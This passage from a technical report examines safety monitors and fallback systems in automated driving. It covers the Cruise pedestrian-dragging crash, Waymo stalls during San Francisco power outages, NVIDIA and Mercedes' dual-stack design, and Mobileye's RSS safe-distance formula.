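Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 miles is much better than waiting, but it requires better sensing. A system can also respond in stages, as the Collins system did on the runway when it slowed the aircraft before deciding whether to stop it. Uber's software could have warned the operator and braked gently during the second it spent checking.

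After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms once it was gone. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance of a car at 45, so its software can wait for clearer evidence before braking hard.

### San Francisco: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres) at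 up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to analyze the crash and published a partly redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024), which explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software chose a response partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit. In this case, it estimated a side impact, so the car pulled over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

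The software located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. By then, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the map, and the software rejected the place where the car had stopped.

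The car never detected that it was dragging someone, although her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Her body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. About four seconds after the car set off, this mismatch triggered a fault response that stopped it. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A simple check on wheel speeds therefore limited the harm after the car's perception had failed, but only by chance, because the check was meant to detect faults in the car.

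Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman is more critical of the driving before the impact. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her completely if it had braked when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

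The accounts agree about what happened next. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath, and he thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a longer paper on the crash, adds that waiting for remote staff to confirm could have avoided the dragging entirely.

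Cruise had drawn intense criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests this may have encouraged its engineers to clear the road quickly, which could explain why the cars moved so soon.

### Short missions and backups that must perceive

A fail-operational car needs a planned response to each kind of fault. Cruise ranked faults by how much driving ability remained:

| Degraded state | Remaining ability | Response |
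|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Carry on for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Full, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced, and at risk of getting worse | Pull over at a safe place |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system lost | Use the backup to steer away from places such as junctions while slowing to a stop |
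| 5 | The main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

Koopman and Wagner call the short journey to safety a failover mission. Because the mission is short, the backup has little time to fail. Suppose the main system fails once per 10,000 hours and the backup once per 1,000 hours of use. If the backup needs 30 seconds to pull over, both fail in succession about once per 1.2 billion hours. If it has to drive for an hour to reach a depot, both fail once per 10 million hours. Both results assume that the failures are independent and that the backup is working when the mission begins.

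A short mission protects much less against mistakes in perception than against equipment breakdowns. The Cruise car's equipment worked and it travelled only 20 feet, but a mistake in perception still made its response harmful.

To pull over safely, a backup system has to find an empty space and detect any people in the way, so it must solve much of the same perception problem as the main system. Stopping in the lane requires far less perception but may leave the car in a dangerous place.

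The industry calls the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only that the car has reached a stable stop, which may not be the option with the least risk.

Sometimes neither stopping nor moving is clearly safe. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 20 times as harmful as a typical crash into a stationary car. On a city street, there might be a one in 1,000 chance that another vehicle hits the stopped car in the minute before a remote worker answers. Moving immediately is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 20,000. On a motorway at night, the chance of being hit might be one in 20, which raises the threshold to one in 400.

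These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed rule such as "always clear the lane" is dangerous. The Cruise car had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, so the chance that someone was underneath was far above either threshold.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

A single car can wait for a person to confirm its next move, but a whole fleet may need answers at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

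A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 10. If a power cut raises this to 30, after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. An operator that based staffing on the average number of requests would miss this problem, because one event affects many cars at once.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

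City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stoppages too, because Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports that Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area.

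SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo later told a state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

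A stationary car may therefore endanger someone several streets away even when its passengers are safe. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not detect this danger.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also relies more on the driving software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

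The problem continued in 2026. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Separately, in November, the state ordered Waymo off its freeways because of an "imminent hazard" after incidents in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The same week, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars stopped at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), though driving through the water might not have been safe either.

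## A production car with a learned driver and a conventional safety stack

Uber's test car had two systems that could brake for a pedestrian, and the company switched one off because they could conflict. In a January 2026 announcement, the chip company NVIDIA described two systems that run in parallel in the driving software it developed with Mercedes-Benz for the CLA saloon. It said an end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. A stack is the chain of programs that turns sensor data into steering and braking commands.

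The second stack is there because engineers cannot check an end-to-end network part by part, a problem that Salay and colleagues described. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said when the company launched its Halos safety programme in March 2025 that such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

### Release and supervision

Mercedes sells the function as MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. The driver enters a destination, and the car steers, changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Mercedes-Benz's factsheet *MB.DRIVE* (2026) describes such systems as aids that do not relieve drivers of their responsibility. The companies have also used the label "Level 2++", but La Rocco points out in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that no standard defines it.

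The release has been slower than NVIDIA first suggested. TechDefused reported in January 2026 that the company expected the car on US roads in the first quarter. DeMattia reported in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that selected owners in California were to get early access in December 2026, and the rest of the country in spring 2027. World Auto Forum's *Mercedes targets year-end Germany rollout for urban assisted driving* reported that Mercedes planned a similar trial in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026, and that in May it was working with the German transport ministry and the road traffic agency KBA.

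Customers in China already have a system with the same name, but Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* credits it to another partner, Momenta, so experience there is not evidence about NVIDIA's software. Too few NVIDIA-equipped cars are driving customers through cities for crash statistics and recalls to reveal much yet.

Journalists have driven the system in demonstrations that Mercedes arranged, mostly in larger models than the CLA. In SlashGear's *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, the car crossed the centre line into oncoming lanes more than once, and the tester had to steer it back. It also began to turn right while a pedestrian was crossing, and the tester braked. In Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, the car tried to pass a stopped bus without enough room to pull back in, and later stopped for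 a sign that did not exist. La Rocco's car turned right in Berlin so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve slightly.

The complete system sometimes chose a manoeuvre that a person had to correct, but these drives lasted about an hour or less, which is too short to measure how often it makes mistakes. They also can't show how well the second stack works, because when a driver brakes early, no one learns whether the car would have braked a moment later.

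People are poor at detecting rare failures, as the NTSB noted after the Tempe crash, so the human driver's job becomes harder as the two stacks work better together. If the learned driver proposes something dangerous once in 100 hours and the second stack stops nine in ten of these plans, the human driver has to catch one mistake per 1,000 hours. For someone who uses the system for an hour a day, that is one mistake every three years or so, on average.

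### What the second stack senses and checks

Mercedes lists ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, and the car has no lidar. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, so at normal driving speeds both stacks have to rely on cameras and radar. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, writes that the second stack provides redundancy "across AV sensing, planning and execution". This could mean that each stack has some sensors of its own, or only that each uses its own software to read the same sensors. Separate software would give no protection if a dirty windscreen blocked a camera that both stacks need.

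A diagram of the general design in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows an end-to-end network beside a modular stack with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. It also has boxes for safety guardrails and for anomalies and uncertainty. The car's controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". The modular stack therefore appears to build its own picture of the road, predict what other road users will do, and prepare its own plan.

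NVIDIA described the guardrails in more detail in June 2026, although it was writing about robotaxis, not the CLA. It called them "deterministic, rule-based functions" that engineers have analysed and designed to behave within defined bounds. The guardrails include a perception component and familiar driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning.

Software described as "classical" or "deterministic" can still use machine learning. The NVIDIA safety report contrasts end-to-end driving with an older generation of modular software, which used several neural networks for perception. NVIDIA's general driving software runs more than 20 networks at once, alongside conventional image processing. If the CLA's second stack has inherited this design, "classical" describes how its parts fit together and how it plans, while its perception is still learned.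 A trained network is also deterministic in the sense that the same image normally produces the same output, so a network that misses a pedestrian in an image will normally miss that pedestrian again if given the same image.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a car like this would be "unassuredly guarded". If the learned driver's networks missed a pedestrian, protection would depend on the safety stack's networks detecting that person. NVIDIA's safety report describes a single "data factory" that selects and labels images for training, so the networks in both stacks may miss the same people.

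### Choosing between two plans

The companies' accounts of how the car chooses between the stacks differ slightly. In the product brief, the car follows the learned plan if it passes validation and otherwise uses the fallback, much as in the Simplex architecture. TechDefused's report on a keynote by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a "policy and safety evaluator" that decides which stack is active at each moment. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car picks the safest and most comfortable path. Sarah Tariq, NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous driving software, said that this was usually the learned one.

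A selector that adds up scores for safety and comfort can choose a less safe plan because it is more comfortable. Suppose the learned plan passes a cyclist smoothly with 0.9 metres to spare, and the second stack would brake and wait. The learned plan might score 6 out of ten for safety and 9 for comfort, and the second plan 9 and 4, so the selector would choose the learned plan by 15 to 13. A selector with a fixed minimum of 1.5 metres would reject the learned plan. A safety monitor in the sense of Wagner and colleagues must use a fixed limit like this, because its rule must hold whatever else is true of the plan. The car could also combine the two methods by discarding unsafe plans and then choosing the most comfortable of the rest.

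A fixed minimum is harder to write for city driving than this example suggests. The rule "never cross the centre line" would have stopped the car that worried SlashGear's tester, but it would also leave the car stuck behind double-parked vans. The selector has to determine whether the oncoming lane will stay clear for long enough, which requires distances and speeds from perception.

### Certificates and the Euro NCAP score

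NVIDIA calls the second stack "safety-certified". The specific integrity levels that it lists belong to other parts of the car:

| Part | Level or assessment |
|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0, the operating system | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| NVIDIA's core development process | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Orin, the main chip | ASIL D for design faults, ASIL B for random hardware faults |
| DRIVE AV, the driving software | UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems; no ASIL given |

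An ASIL D operating system should run each program on time and stop one from overwriting another's memory, which addresses part of the independence condition in ASIL decomposition. But it does not ensure that a program detects pedestrians correctly. To claim the D + QM split, NVIDIA would also need ASIL D for the second stack and the selector.

Both stacks run on a single Orin chip, according to RoboHorizon, so a fault that halts the chip stops both. ISO 26262's target for a function at ASIL B is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per ten million hours, compared with one per hundred million at ASIL D. According to NVIDIA's safety report, its Level 2 system detects such failures and returns control to the driver. Cars that drive without supervision have to be fail-operational. Kani told Quartz that this would take more computing power than one Orin provides, as well as redundant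 sensors, including lidar. NVIDIA and Mercedes have announced an S-Class for robotaxi services, which Soares describes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* as having redundant computers, lidar and the same pair of stacks. This is a plan for a future service, so it isn't evidence of how well the CLA's simpler hardware works.

NVIDIA also cites the CLA's rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which named the car the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. The score covers the whole car, including how well the body protects its occupants. The categories closest to automated driving cover functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. The rating is evidence about emergency braking, which NVIDIA counts among its guardrails for robotaxis, but it provides little evidence about how well the two stacks work together.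 Mercedes had not released point-to-point driving in Europe when Euro NCAP rated the car, and the programme does not test whether the selector rejects a bad plan.

### A small monitor or a second driver?

NVIDIA's conventional safety stack is much closer to a second driver than to a small monitor like the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator's, which had five rules and three main states. NVIDIA's stack perceives, predicts and plans, even if some of its guardrails are simple rules. According to TechDefused, it took five to seven years to develop and mirrors what the learned stack does.

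This reduces the saving Wagner and colleagues had in mind. NVIDIA counts 7 million lines of safety-assessed code in all of Halos. Only some belong to the second stack, but even a ten-line rule depends on the operating system and sensor software beneath it. The second stack as a whole is too complex for Rushby's argument from a "possibly perfect" monitor, although the argument might apply to a few of its rules.

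Huang described the second stack as fully traceable, and engineers can take traceable code through the V model in the usual way. They still avoid having to review that code again whenever NVIDIA retrains the learned driver. However, the company would have to measure the two stacks together again, because a monitor's coverage can fall as the driver it guards changes. The second stack also has an easier job than an ordinary driver. It can be clumsy in traffic because the learned stack does most of the driving. Its fallback only has to keep the car safe until the learned stack recovers or the human takes over.

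Two differently built drivers may also make different mistakes. An end-to-end network might copy a bad habit from human drivers, while a modular planner might misjudge a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. This is a good reason to expect fewer dangerous plans to get through, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two failure rates, because Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs applies here too.

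If the conventional stack were good enough to be assured by itself, Mercedes could in principle sell the car without the learned stack, which is there because it drives more naturally. Koopman and Wagner's division between safety and "drivability" would still hold in that case, but the conventional part would have become a very large program.

### Mobileye's safe-distance rule

A check can be much smaller if it leaves out perception. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published one in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, describes it. The best-known RSS rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead.

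The rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly could. The following car, in the worst case, speeds up during its response time and then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. If the following car's speed is *v* and the leading car's is *u*, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here *ρ* is the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during it, *b* the following car's braking rate and *B* the hardest braking by the car ahead. The first two terms are the distance covered before braking starts, the third is the braking distance, and the last is the distance the leading car covers while it stops.

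Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. The four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, so the car must stay at least 40.4 metres behind. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Following car sure to brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
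| Response time of 1 second | 57 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Car ahead hits an obstacle and stops at once | 65 m |

Engineers have to choose these values. A cautious gap of 40 metres, or two seconds, encourages other drivers to cut in when traffic is busy. A gap of 22 metres is easier to keep but leaves the car too close if it has worn tyres. Neither gap allows for the last row, because RSS requires the car to guard only against reasonably foreseeable behaviour. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but others may still crash into it. NVIDIA's safety report says that the company contributed to IEEE 2846, a standard about the assumptions used in such models, but this does not show that the CLA uses RSS.

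RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where parked cars may hide a pedestrian. Because it includes assumptions about how other road users move, it can handle oncoming cars and crossing cyclists, which the lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues does not cover.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that all of this assumes perception is correct. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors measure 20, the calculated safe distance is 40 metres when it should be 51. A car that keeps to 40 metres is then 11 metres too close, with no violation detected. Mobileye treats perception as a separate problem. Its design for driverless cars has one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar.

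To apply the rule to a lane change, a car needs long-range sensors. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a Mercedes in hands-free highway mode that began to move into the path of a fast-approaching car, so the tester had to grab the wheel. If the Mercedes were travelling at 25 metres per second and the other car at 35, RSS would require a gap of about 141 metres before the Mercedes could pull out, under the same assumptions. A computer can calculate this gap almost instantly, but the car must first detect the vehicle at that distance behind it and measure its speed.

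RSS is a small monitor that checks plans, but it depends on perception, which is a large and separate problem. Its advantage is that outsiders can read the formula, dispute the values and recompute the result from a recorded drive. NVIDIA's guardrails may contain a similar rule, but the company's general descriptions give no thresholds to check.

### Checks disclosed by other developers

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes software in which a learned driver generates the car's path and an onboard validation layer then verifies it. The learned model also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects and road layout, which makes such checks possible. If the validation layer relies on that description alone, it cannot detect a cyclist the model missed.

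Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, calls its approach Verifiable AI. Learned models propose and rank possible manoeuvres, and engineers add fixed rules, which the company calls invariants, for matters such as traffic lights and emergency vehicles.

NVIDIA's current page for robotaxi developers, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes the company's learned driving model as paired with "independent safety checks". The three companies have therefore arrived at broadly the same arrangement. Their descriptions show that a check exists but are too general for an outsider to work out how many dangerous plans it would stop.

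### Evidence an outsider would need

To judge NVIDIA's claim, an assessor would first need a diagram of the actual CLA showing every sensor, neural network and processor that each stack depends on. The diagram would settle whether the second stack can detect a pedestrian that the first one misses. The assessor would also need the selector's rules, the integrity level of each part, and an explanation of what happens when only one stack detects an object.

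The next requirement is to measure the second stack's coverage of the learned driver's own mistakes. Engineers could collect dangerous plans from simulation and road tests and replay them with the second stack switched on, much as Terrosi and colleagues did with their monitor. By the rule of three, 300 such plans without a miss would support a coverage of 99% for that version of the driver. The engineers would have to repeat the measurement after each significant update and publish the false alarms too.

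Road data could then show how often each layer was needed. The useful figures are how many times per thousand hours the conventional stack overrode the learned one, how many of those overrides were unnecessary, and how often the human driver had to correct both. The last figure matters most for a Level 2 car because it measures how often only the human prevented harm.

An independent laboratory could do some of this without the companies' help. Thatcham Research's track test of Volvo's emergency brake would also work on a CLA. But if the car stopped, the testers would not know whether the second stack had intervened or the learned driver had braked. To find out, they would need a log of which plan controlled the car at each moment. Investigators would need the same log after a crash, to reconstruct its last seconds as the NTSB did in Tempe.
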